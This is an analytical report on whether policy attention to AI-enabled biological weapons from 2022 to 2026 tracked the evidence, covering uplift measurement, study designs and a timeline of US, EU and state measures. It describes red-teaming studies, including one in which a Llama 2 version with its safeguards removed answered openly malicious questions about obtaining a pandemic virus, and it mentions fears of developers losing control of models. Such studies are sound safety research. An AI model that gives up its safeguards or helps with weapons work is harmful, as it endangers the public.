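# Did policy attention to AI-enabled biological weapons follow the evidence?

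## How AI could change the risk of a biological attack, and what counts as evidence

Biological weapons are organisms or toxins that people release on purpose to cause illness or death. Since 2023, governments and AI companies have treated help with such weapons as a leading danger of advanced AI. Laws mention it, government institutes test for it, and company safety rules set thresholds for it. The worry covers two kinds of AI model. Large language models (LLMs), such as those behind chatbots, are general models trained mainly on text. Scientists use biological design tools, which are specialised models trained on biological data, to predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological structures.

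Policy attention came before the measurements. In July 2023 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, warned US senators of a substantial risk that within two to three years AI would enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks (Center for AI Policy, *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing*). The first controlled comparisons of people using an LLM with people using only the internet appeared in January 2024. The research organisation RAND published one (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*), and OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, published another. Neither found a statistically significant difference between the groups.

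How much that six-month gap matters depends on what an AI model would have to do to make an attack more likely, and on which kinds of study could detect that.

### The risk chain

To carry out a biological attack, someone has to form the intent, make a plan, obtain materials, produce the agent and release it, and a failure at any step ends the attempt. Biosecurity researchers call this sequence the risk chain. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) turned it into a simple mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More*, two years before ChatGPT came out.

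In *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, Olvera gives an example in which seven steps each have a 50% chance of success, which leaves less than a 1% chance that all seven succeed. The table extends that example with illustrative numbers, which are not estimates for any real step.

| Chance of success at each of seven steps | Chance that the whole chain succeeds |
|---|---|
| 50% at all seven | 0.8% (1 in 128) |
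| 90% at one, 50% at six | 1.4% (1 in 71) |
| 90% at three, 50% at four | 4.6% (1 in 22) |
| 90% at all seven | 48% (about 1 in 2) |
| 90% at six, 1% at one | 0.5% (1 in 188) |

Raising the chance of success at one step from 50% to 90% raises the overall chance from 0.8% to 1.4%. An individual attacker would still almost certainly fail, so Olvera concludes that help with some steps leaves the overall odds extremely low. But the increase matters more when all attempts are counted. In *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) define expected harm as the number of attempts, times the chance of success, times the harm per success. By that formula, making success 1.8 times as likely also makes the expected harm 1.8 times as large, however small the starting chance was.

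Help at several steps compounds, so improving three steps makes success almost six times as likely, and improving seven makes it about sixty times as likely. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026), a paper about a protein model, draws on Sandberg and Nelson to argue that easing several steps in effect shortens the chain. In the model in *Who Should We Fear More*, weak actors far outnumber powerful ones, but a powerful actor is the more likely source of an attack when the chain has many steps. As the number of steps falls, weak actors quickly become the more likely source.

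The last row of the table gives the best reason for calm. If one step has a 1% chance of success, help with the other steps cannot raise the overall chance above 1%. Sandberg and Nelson likewise found that the hardest step is mainly what limits an actor. Much of the dispute about AI and biology is therefore about whether AI helps with the hardest steps. Olvera identifies these as physical work, which requires equipment, practice and tacit knowledge (practical know-how that is hard to write down and usually learned by doing). Anterola and colleagues agree that hands-on work is the bottleneck for now, but argue that design tools and laboratory automation are already easing it.

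They also point out that simply multiplying the stages' probabilities can make an attack look harder than it is. Some stages offer several routes, and only one has to work. If an attacker can try two independent routes, each with a 50% chance of working, the chance of completing that stage is 75%.

### Uplift

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with the resources they would otherwise have, usually the internet. A chatbot that correctly answers a question about a dangerous subject gives no uplift to someone who would have found the same answer just as quickly with a search engine. To measure uplift, researchers therefore need a control group that does the same task without the model.

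Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose expressing the result as performance with AI divided by performance without it. If 20% of the control group complete a task and 30% of the AI group do, the ratio is 1.5. Ratios make it easier to compare studies that use different scales, but they don't show how high the success rates are. A rise from 1% to 2% and a rise from 40% to 80% both give a ratio of 2, yet they have very different implications for a seven-step chain. If the control group scores zero, the ratio has no finite value, and Vaccaro and colleagues would treat that as a warning that the model has made something newly possible.

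The baseline for measuring uplift also changes. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, notes that search engines now contain AI, so a control group with ordinary internet access may also get some help from AI. OpenAI's safety framework, in the wording that Anterola and colleagues reproduce, compares a model with the tools available in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The same model could therefore show large uplift over the tools of 2021 and very little over the internet of 2026. According to *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026), OpenAI has also used "uplift" for differences between versions of a model, while most others use it for differences in what people can do.

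### Why language models and design tools pose different risks

Sandbrink (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, distinguished the two kinds of system by what they might change. An LLM can gather scattered knowledge, explain it in terms a beginner can follow, and raise points the user did not know to ask about. It may later help people plan and troubleshoot laboratory work. These abilities widen access to dangers that already exist, and they most help novices, people with little or no laboratory training in biology. If a chatbot makes the work look achievable, more people may also try it, even if nobody's skill has improved.

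Design tools could instead increase the maximum harm an attack might do, by helping people make agents worse than any now known. For now, they are mainly useful to people with training and a laboratory. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, stresses that an AI-enabled design is a digital prediction and can't hurt anyone until someone produces it. The supply of such software is growing fast. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the four years before.

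LLMs and design tools may not stay separate. Sandbrink expected LLMs to let people operate design tools in plain language, which would raise the maximum harm that more people could cause. But in the same article, Sandbrink called these risks "still largely speculative" and asked for careful studies of how much AI helps beyond what the internet already provides.

### Kinds of evidence, from weak to strong

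How much a result can show depends on its internal and external validity. Internal validity means that nothing except the AI model is likely to explain the difference. External validity is the degree to which the result would hold for other people, tasks and settings, in this case for someone attempting every step of a real attack. Studies of AI and biology have tended to be weak on one or the other.

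Demonstrations without a control group rank lowest as evidence. In the best-known early case, three groups of three or four students without scientific training used chatbots to look for information relevant to an attack (Soice and colleagues, 2023, as described in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* by Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024). The exercise showed that chatbots could supply such information, but not that they added anything to the internet, because no group used the internet alone. Much red-teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful output from a model, also lacks a control group. Vaccaro and colleagues observe that these exercises end as soon as the harmful content appears, before anyone learns whether a user could use it.

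Question benchmarks are a little better because anyone can repeat them and use them to compare models, but they have no human participants. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024), a set of questions on hazardous knowledge, leaves out material that would be dangerous to publish, and some of the areas it covers consist mainly of things a low-skilled person can find online. A high score on such questions shows that a model has the knowledge, but not whether using the model would make someone more capable of carrying out a biological attack.

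Uplift first becomes measurable in planning studies with a control group. RAND's study had 15 groups of three, all with internet access and some with a chatbot as well, and experts scored their plans. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger version, run for Amazon on an unreleased model, with 139 teams in the biology part. Some teams planned with only a search engine, some had the model from the start, and some planned without it on one day and revised with it on another. Experts scored the plans without knowing which had involved the model. To count as material, a gain had to be statistically significant, amount to at least 10% of the scoring scale, and appear in both new and revised plans.

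No gain in biology met that standard, yet the experts rated 19% of the model's biology material as equal to or better than expert instruction. Together, these findings illustrate why the quality of a model's answers is a poor measure of uplift.

Planning studies have two weaknesses. Nobody carries out the plans, so every score is an expert's guess about what would happen. Many of the studies also end in a null result, meaning they find no statistically significant difference, which doesn't prove that there is none. How informative a null result is depends on the study's statistical power, which is the chance that it would detect a real effect of a given size.

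Wet-lab trials provide stronger evidence because participants handle physical materials and tacit knowledge matters. Olvera reports that in the largest trial so far, run by the research group ActiveSite, novices with LLMs from mid-2025 did better on individual tasks but showed no meaningful improvement on complete workflows. One would expect that pattern from the risk chain. Such trials are expensive and difficult to run. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) says that staff must watch participants directly, both for safety and to collect data. It also assumes that most participants will be college students, who are a poor proxy for would-be attackers. The trials use safe substitute tasks and stop well short of an attack. Nobody has tested the full chain or will do so, because such a test would be unethical.

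Expert forecasts cover the full chain, and they are the only evidence here about models that do not exist yet. As evidence about present models, they are weaker than any controlled study. Anterola and colleagues contrast biological attacks with cybersecurity, where forecasters can check their estimates against breach reports and other records. Sophisticated biological attacks are too rare to have produced such a record, so a wrong estimate can go uncorrected indefinitely.

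A real incident would be the strongest evidence, provided that investigators could show the attacker needed the AI model, since CSET holds that even non-experts can already cause biological harm without AI. The absence of incidents is very weak evidence that AI has not raised the risk. If AI doubled the yearly chance of a major attack from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000, the chance of ten years without one would fall only from 99% to 98%.

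### Three senses in which attention can track evidence

Policy prominence is how central a risk is in laws, official statements, hearings, testing programmes and company safety rules. The question of whether it followed the evidence combines three separate issues, and a government or company can do well on one and badly on another.

Whether policy attention came after the evidence depends on the kind of evidence required. When Amodei addressed the senators, Soice and colleagues had already run their classroom exercise, but the controlled comparisons were still half a year away. Acting before the evidence arrives is not necessarily a mistake. Sandbrink called the risks speculative but still thought it prudent to adopt some measures immediately, because AI capabilities could advance quickly.

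Direction is whether attention moves with the evidence. Attention should rise when a good study finds uplift and fall when a good study does not find it, in proportion to the study's strength, so a small null result should lower it only slightly. If attention rises whatever the results are, something other than the results is driving it, even if the danger later turns out to be real.

Targeting refers to whether policymakers focus on LLMs or design tools, on the planning steps or the physical ones, and on safeguards inside AI models or checks elsewhere in the chain. They could wait for the evidence and respond to every new result, yet still focus on the wrong things. CSET warned early that focusing on AI alone may draw attention away from older gaps in biosecurity. Its example of a useful barrier was screening orders for synthetic DNA, a check on materials that applies whether or not the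 customer has used a chatbot.

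## The policy record from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out, the White House published a Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Its five principles concerned safe systems, discrimination, privacy, notice to the people affected, and the option of dealing with a human instead of an automated system. A year later, President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI with a section on weapons of mass destruction, in which he directed officials to examine biological weapons in particular.

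We can judge how prominent the risk became from documents like these, which show whether officials named biology, how high they ranked it, and whether anyone had to act on it. A testing programme goes further than a warning at a hearing because it costs money and can produce evidence, and a company that ignores a binding duty may face a penalty. The table gives the type of each measure, and its last column gives the evidence on AI and biology that the drafters or speakers cited, or public research they could have cited that day.

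| Date | Measure (kind) | Biological content | Evidence cited or available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 March 2023 | Jason Matheny's Senate testimony (statement) | AI could help design pathogens worse than natural ones | None cited on biology |
| 18 July 2023 | Markey-Budd bills (proposed duties for a federal agency) | Assess AI's role in biological threats | "Increasing warnings" cited; a classroom exercise without a control group available |
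| 21 July 2023 | White House commitments (voluntary testing) | Biology first among the risks to test for | None cited; same exercise available |
| 25 July 2023 | Senate hearing (statement) | Amodei's warning of large-scale attacks | Anthropic's internal study cited |
| 30 October 2023 | Executive Order 14110 (binding reports, testing, studies) | Companies report tests on biological weapons; agencies assess the risk | None cited; a preliminary RAND study available |
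| 1 November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration (statement) | Biotechnology an area of special concern | None cited; same RAND study available |
| 25 January 2024 | RAND announces its controlled comparison | | No significant difference |
| May 2024 | First results from the UK AI Safety Institute (testing programme) | Models answer biology and chemistry questions | Its own results; null results from RAND and OpenAI available |
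| June 2024 | EU AI Act (binding duties) | Easier access to biological weapons among the systemic risks | None cited; same null results available |
| 29 September 2024 | California's SB 1047, vetoed (proposed duties) | Mass-casualty weapons among the critical harms | Same null results available |
| 20 January 2025 | President Trump rescinds Order 14110 | Federal reporting duty ends | None cited on biology |
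| 10 July 2025 | EU code of practice (voluntary way to meet binding duties) | Biological weapons among four risks that companies must assess | Company tests of newer models available |
| 23 July 2025 | US AI Action Plan (instructions to agencies) | A section on biosecurity | None cited; same tests available |
| 29 September 2025 | California's SB 53 (binding duties) | Expert-level help with a biological weapon is a catastrophic risk | An expert report that drew on company tests |
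| December 2025 | New York's RAISE Act (binding from 2027) | Biological weapons among the harms covered | Company tests available |
| 2 June 2026 | Executive Order 14409 (voluntary testing) | None | Not applicable |
| 29 September 2026 | White House accord (voluntary commitment) | Biosecurity named after cybersecurity | A laboratory trial with novices available |

All the measures of 2023 came before any published controlled comparison. They include statements, testing programmes and one binding duty.

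### Warnings to Congress in early 2023

Jason Matheny, the president of RAND, raised the subject in Congress three times in under eight weeks. On 28 February he spoke to the House intelligence committee about two threats, synthetic biology and AI (RAND (2023)). In written testimony to a Senate committee on 8 March, he listed new cyber weapons, mass disinformation and the design of advanced biological weapons as dangers for which the country was unprepared (Matheny (2023), in *Challenges to U.S. National Security and Competitiveness Posed by AI*). Seven of his eight recommendations were about other matters, such as tracking AI chips and bringing in experts from industry. The last was to spend more on biosecurity, because AI might design pathogens much more destructive than those found in nature. On 19 April he told other senators that new cyber weapons and bioweapons without reliable defences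 kept him up at night (Matheny (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence*).

The March testimony has footnotes for America's lead in AI and for China's plans, but none for the biological claim, which is not unusual in so short a statement. Matheny had also run the US intelligence community's research agency, so he may have known more than he could cite, but outsiders could not check the claim.

The claim RAND's president made to the senators was also about designing pathogens worse than any now known. RAND's own comparison, ten months later, tested whether chatbots helped people plan an attack. Its null result therefore provides almost no evidence for or against that claim.

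### Eight days in July 2023

By the summer, concern had widened to include how AI might help people with little training. On 18 July, Senators Edward Markey, a Democrat, and Ted Budd, a Republican, announced two bills. The main one, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023), would have required a senior health official to assess threats to public health and national security from advances in AI and other new technologies. This would have included monitoring how AI could help someone develop novel pathogens, according to a summary by the law firm Akin Gump, *Lawmakers Introduce Bipartisan Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023). The companion bill concerned a public health strategy for such threats.

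The press release from Senator Markey's office, *Sens. Markey, Budd Announce Legislation to Assess Health Security Risks of AI* (2023), gave "increasing warnings" as the background to the bills and cited no study, so earlier warnings were serving as grounds for new measures. But the senators wanted an official assessment, which is a sensible response to warnings that nobody has tested. The risk assessment bill didn't get them one. AIP's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Risk Assessment Act* (2023) records no action on it after its introduction on 19 July.

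Three days after the announcement, the White House published safety commitments from seven AI companies in *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). The companies promised to red-team their models before major releases. The list of subjects to test starts with biological, chemical and radiological risks, where the companies were to look at how a model might lower the barriers to developing, acquiring or using a weapon. It then covers cyberattacks, control of physical systems, self-replication and bias.

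These promises applied only to future models more powerful than those then on the market, which included GPT-4 and Claude 2. That makes the missing citations easier to understand, since no study could have measured models that did not exist yet. According to the text, methods for testing a model's safety and capabilities were also still an open area of research.

Senator Richard Blumenthal called the commitments "unspecific and unenforceable" when he opened a hearing on AI regulation on 25 July. He also spoke of pandemic-grade viruses and of witnesses who expected severe biological dangers within two years (Hendrix, 2023). Senator Josh Hawley's stated priorities were workers, children, consumers and national security, while Senator Amy Klobuchar was particularly interested in elections. Biology had become a prominent concern by then, but it was still one of several.

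Amodei spent most of his opening remarks on biological risk. He was also the only one of these speakers to offer evidence, a six-month study by Anthropic and biosecurity experts. He said that current models could fill in some steps that people cannot learn from Google or textbooks, though incompletely and unreliably. This is a claim about uplift, but he did not describe the study's design, give any numbers or mention a control group. He added that Anthropic had briefed US officials, who found the results disquieting. Officials may therefore have had more evidence than the public record shows, which is a reason to be cautious about judging any 2023 policy measure by its citations.

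### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, on 30 October 2023. Its opening statement of policy lists biotechnology first among AI's most pressing security risks, and a later section addresses chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, "with a particular focus on biological weapons".

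Its binding part was a reporting requirement for developers of "dual-use foundation models". These are large general models that perform well, or could easily be modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The definition's first example is a model that makes it substantially easier for non-experts to design, make, acquire or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. Adding safeguards did not exempt a model from the definition.

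The Commerce Department had 90 days to make these developers report their red-team results to the government. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the department's standards body, was to write guidance on the tests. Until it did, the reports had to include any tests on whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire or use biological weapons. This interim requirement did not mention chemical or nuclear weapons. Companies had to report only tests they had chosen to run. Until a fuller definition was set, the reporting duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, with a lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

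The 90-day deadline fell on 28 January 2024, three days after RAND announced its comparison. The US government had therefore set its first binding requirement on AI and biological weapons before anyone had published a controlled measurement of the danger.

The remaining provisions mostly told somebody to find something out:

- The Department of Energy had 270 days to plan tools for testing whether models could produce outputs that posed biological, chemical, nuclear and other threats. The tools had to cover "near-term extrapolations" of AI capabilities as well as current ones.
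- NIST had the same time to start work on benchmarks for harmful capabilities, with cybersecurity and biosecurity as the named examples.
- The Department of Homeland Security had 180 days to evaluate how people might misuse AI to develop or produce CBRN weapons. It was to consult AI companies and outside testers, and to send the president recommendations on regulating the models.
- The Department of Defense had 120 days to commission a study from the National Academies, the main scientific advisory body in the United States. The study was to cover how AI could raise biosecurity risks, how it could lower them, and whether the government's own pathogen data should go into training AI models.

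The order also set up reviews of federal data that might help someone build a CBRN weapon and called for a framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA.

None of these provisions cites a study, but executive orders seldom do, so the absence proves little by itself. RAND had released a preliminary study two weeks earlier. Its announcement, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), raised the possibility that attacks which once failed for lack of knowledge could succeed with help from AI. The controlled results came in January.

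CSET's *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* raised this gap at the time, asking which framework experts would use to evaluate biological risk with and without AI tools. The order left this question of how to assess uplift to the evaluators.

Most of this is hard to fault as a response to weak evidence. The biological provisions did not require any company to stop training or withhold a model, and the government would have learned something from them whether or not the danger was real. The section on synthetic DNA, however, justified screening partly by asserting, without support, that AI could substantially increase the risk of misuse.

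### Bletchley and the government testing programmes

Two days after Biden signed the order, 28 countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union issued the Bletchley Declaration at an AI summit in England. They wrote that they were "especially concerned" about risks from the most advanced models in cybersecurity and biotechnology, and warned that such models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. The declaration cited no research and created no duties. It does show how far the concern had spread in the eight months since Matheny's testimony, because biology was now one of the few AI risks that the United States and China would name in the same document.

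The summit also brought plans for permanent testing. Britain set up an AI Safety Institute, and the United States created one inside NIST. The British institute published its first results in May 2024. It had asked five LLMs more than 600 unpublished questions in chemistry and biology, and several answered about as well as people with PhD-level training. Like other question benchmarks, the test measured knowledge rather than uplift, so the result doesn't conflict with the null results from RAND and OpenAI four months earlier.

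NIST then reached agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the agreements left out some leading companies and did not provide for public reporting of the tests. In late 2024 the American and British institutes jointly tested OpenAI's o1 and an updated version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, partly for biological capabilities, so governments were by then producing their own evidence, on terms the companies had agreed to.

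### Binding duties after the null results

The strongest legal measures came after January 2024. These laws give biology no less space than the documents of 2023 did, and they do not mention the results of the controlled studies. This suggests that lawmakers may not have been following the studies closely.

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in the summer of 2024, requires developers of the most capable general models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". An explanatory passage at the front gives examples, with easier access to CBRN weapons early in the list, before cyberattacks, control of physical systems and self-replication. The order and much of the wording match the White House commitments of July 2023. The binding law therefore repeats much of a list that seven companies had accepted as a voluntary guide to testing before any controlled study existed.

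California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent "critical harms", including the creation or use of a biological weapon that caused mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that the state should not wait for a catastrophe, but he objected to a solution that was not informed by "an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He questioned the evidence for the bill as a whole and its focus on the largest models, without arguing that the biological risk was small.

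The federal reporting requirement ended less than a year after reports were first due. President Donald Trump rescinded Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, along with dozens of other Biden-era measures. He cited no finding about biology. In March, two months later, the National Academies published the study that the order had called for.

After the rescission, the Trump administration wanted lighter rules for AI and dropped the compulsory reports, but it remained concerned about biological risks. In May 2025 Trump signed the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), an order on dangerous pathogen research that gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the DNA screening framework that had grown out of Biden's order. In June the Commerce Department renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and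 told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", including biosecurity. The AI Action Plan of 23 July warned in its biosecurity section that AI could open new ways for malicious people to make harmful pathogens, and it asked the renamed centre to evaluate advanced models for such risks.

The EU published a code of practice on 10 July 2025 to help developers comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties are binding whether or not a developer signs. Companies that sign must always assess the risks of CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. The code lists human uplift studies as a suitable method, alongside benchmarks and red-teaming. This is one of the few cases where the kind of evidence missing in 2023 became part of a legal regime, though companies can still choose a weaker method.

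Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after his veto. The law requires large developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. Each violation carries a fine of up to $1 million. Expert-level help in creating or releasing a biological weapon counts as a catastrophic risk if it could contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage.

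This time there was an evidence review. In June 2025, a group of experts convened by Newsom reported that the evidence of CBRN risks from novices using AI had grown, even since its draft in March. Around that time, some AI companies had begun to add safeguards because they could no longer rule out a dangerous capability. SB 53 therefore has a better claim than SB 1047 to have followed the evidence, though the group relied heavily on reports about the newest models from the companies the law would regulate.

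New York followed with the RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025. Lawmakers amended it in 2026 to bring it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Like California's law, it requires developers to plan for harms that include biological weapons.

### Cyberattacks take the lead in 2026

The next federal measure on advanced models, Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, did not cover biology. Trump signed it on 2 June 2026. It directed agencies to design a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency was to decide which models qualified, using a classified test of their hacking ability. A model that was excellent at biology but mediocre at hacking would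 therefore fall outside the scheme. The order also ruled out using this part to create any compulsory licence for new models.

Biden's 2023 definition of a dangerous model listed CBRN weapons first and cyberattacks second, whereas cyberattacks were the only criterion in Trump's. The Congressional Research Service saw Trump's order as part of an apparent shift from AI safety towards security against external threats. Congress was moving in a similar direction. In September, LaCasse reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* that members of both parties were floating proposals after recent cyber incidents had raised fears that developers were losing control of their models.

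Biology remained part of the debate. On 10 September Anthropic disclosed five cases of people using its models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) reported in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that the company did not treat these cases as evidence of an imminent threat. They also described a survey of more than 100 national security experts, in which 70% believed that AI already meaningfully increased the risk of someone developing a bioweapon or would do so within two to three years. Federal review of new models still relied on voluntary consultation, despite growing calls for a firmer system.

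On 29 September Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*, the one-page text asks companies to monitor their models for risks that include cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. An internal team, an outside auditor and a board committee would check that the controls worked. Business Standard's *US AI accord* noted that the accord does not specify a common auditor or testing method, so two companies could examine the same biological risk in different ways and both comply.

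Like the commitments of July 2023, the accord is not legally enforceable. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as an invitation to the companies to police themselves. The accord adds outside audits, which the 2023 commitments did not require in that form, and biosecurity now comes after cybersecurity. Its drafters could also draw on ActiveSite's laboratory trial, which was far better evidence than the drafters in 2023 had.

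Further duties were still only proposals at the end of 2026. Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues (2026), in *Deterrence by Resilience*, devoted an appendix to possible laws on biosecurity and AI. After the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, found support in both parties for a mandatory risk-management framework for developers of the most advanced models. But Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, wrote on 1 December that it was unclear what form any federal effort would take and that states might move faster.

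Several bills that autumn did have biotechnology in their titles, but they addressed threats from hackers and rival states, not from novices using chatbots. Two September bills would have the government's cybersecurity agency protect biotechnology companies and genetic data from malicious actors, according to the National Law Review's *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*. The Biotech Defense Act would require a Pentagon strategy on foreign adversaries' biotechnology, including their development of biological agents, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *House Bills Targeting Chinese Technology In U.S. Defense Systems Would Address Biotechnology* (2026).

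## The view that attention ran ahead of the evidence

People who hold this view object that the measures of 2023 came before any published controlled test. Few of them think that AI could never help with a biological weapon. Peppin and colleagues, who reviewed the research in 2024 and updated their review in 2025, concluded that "popular concerns surrounding AI and biorisk are not supported by the available scientific evidence". Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) called the anticipated risk hypothetical in an article sponsored by the US State Department.

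Lentzos and colleagues also traced how the concern spread. In spring 2023 OpenAI published its safety tests of GPT-4. A few weeks later the journal *Science* ran a news story about a classroom exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and many further reports brought the subject to senior policymakers. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, warned before the Bletchley summit that AI could make biological weapons easier to build. The order of events doesn't prove that each one led to the next. The account also starts slightly too late, because Matheny had warned senators on 8 March, before GPT-4 came out. If anything, this supports the sceptics, because it means the first warnings came before even the weak evidence.

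### What the early studies compared

Most of the published evidence in the 2023 debate came from four works. The oldest concerned chemical weapons and involved no chatbots or pathogens. It began when the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons asked Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small American drug-discovery company, to talk about how people might misuse software like its own. Two of its scientists, Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins, took a program that normally helps to avoid toxic molecules and set it to look for them. In under six hours it generated 40,000 candidates, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. These included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the software predicted to be more toxic than a notorious nerve agent.

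The scientists did not make or test any of the molecules. A 2026 review of drug design, *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, correctly notes that the work showed how easily someone could redirect such software, but not that the resulting molecules were toxic. The work had no participants and therefore no control group. By analogy from chemistry, it gives some support to warnings like Matheny's about AI-assisted design, but it provides no evidence about novices with chatbots. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, told Scientific American that regulation could be premature until someone showed that the technology could readily help people develop weapons.

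OpenAI came closer to measuring uplift. Its testers put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, with no loss of accuracy. But the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) does not give the number of testers or questions, or the average time saved. It covers nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological weapons together, so readers cannot tell how much time GPT-4 saved on biology. It also describes no control group that used only the internet.

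OpenAI cautioned that access to GPT-4 was not enough to produce a weapon, and that the testers had not tried to estimate how likely anyone was to misuse the model. Many of the model's answers were too vague to use, impractical, or wrong in ways that could delay an attacker. Saving a few hours would make little difference to a project that takes months.

The best-known of the four was the MIT exercise, which had no group that used only the internet. Soice, Rocha and colleagues (2023), in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?*, gave the students one hour with the chatbots, which suggested possible pandemic agents and gave general information about how people obtain them. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so it is hard to tell how much the chatbots added to what they could have found by searching. The students had already heard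 experts discuss biological risks in class. The researchers kept no detailed records and based the paper on what each group reported at the end of the hour.

Soice and colleagues disclosed most of this. Their methods section calls the work "a qualitative classroom exercise", and elsewhere they say that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic. But their abstract says the results suggest that LLMs "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they ...". Someone who read only the abstract would have come away with a prediction about the world that was based on about ten people in a classroom.

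Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023), in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, ran a larger exercise that autumn. A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run and alter the model. The researchers recruited 17 people, from complete beginners to graduate students in synthetic biology, and gave them one to three hours to ask about obtaining a historical pandemic virus. Each participant used the standard version of Meta's Llama 2 and a version altered to remove its safeguards. Participants were told to make a malicious purpose obvious, and 11 of them followed that instruction closely. The standard version almost always refused, while the altered one nearly always tried to answer.

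No participant obtained all the necessary information, though one came very close. False answers wasted considerable time. When participants missed something, the researchers asked the altered model and found that it could supply the missing item. But they already knew what to ask, which a novice would not. They had also drawn up their checklist from public sources, so an expert, at least, could have found everything on it without the model.

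This exercise compared two versions of the same model. All but one of the 17 participants found the altered version much more helpful, which is clear evidence of what safeguards do. Because every participant had a model, the exercise cannot show how much either version helps beyond what the internet already provides.

### Titus and the missing comparison

Alexander Titus (2023) told senators at a closed-door forum on "doomsday scenarios" on 6 December 2023 that, to his knowledge, nobody had compared what LLMs could tell an attacker with what was already on the internet, to see how much the models added to the existing risk. Titus led a research group on AI and the life sciences at the University of Southern California, and had earlier run the Defense Department's biotechnology programme. He had spoken to many of the people testing whether LLMs could help with biological weapons, and had asked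 each team about this comparison. All the assessments he had seen indicated that the models could pull together information an attacker might find useful.

Sandbrink had asked for the same kind of study six months earlier. Some of the work was already under way. In November, a commenter on the online forum post *Still no strong evidence that LLMs increase bioterrorism risk* pointed out that RAND and the consultancy Gryphon Scientific were writing up a comparison of internet search with and without an LLM. They published it the month after Titus spoke. OpenAI later adopted the design for routine model testing. For the *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), it randomly assigned experts and novices to answer questions with either the internet or a model.

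Titus's testimony deserves more weight than a complaint from someone outside the field, because he asked the testers directly and had a background that makes people willing to talk. Still, a company could have run a comparison without telling him.

He also wanted senators to consider the harm a false alarm could do. In his scenario, fear leads to unnecessary limits on AI in biotechnology, and people die because drugs arrive late or go hungry because food production stops improving. He warned of the opposite mistake too, in which officials underestimate the risk and let the technology advance without any way to measure it. He gave no figures for either, so his statement doesn't show which would do more harm. He proposed measuring what models add to existing risks, and bringing doctors, economists and others into decisions that until then had mostly involved AI developers and biosecurity specialists.

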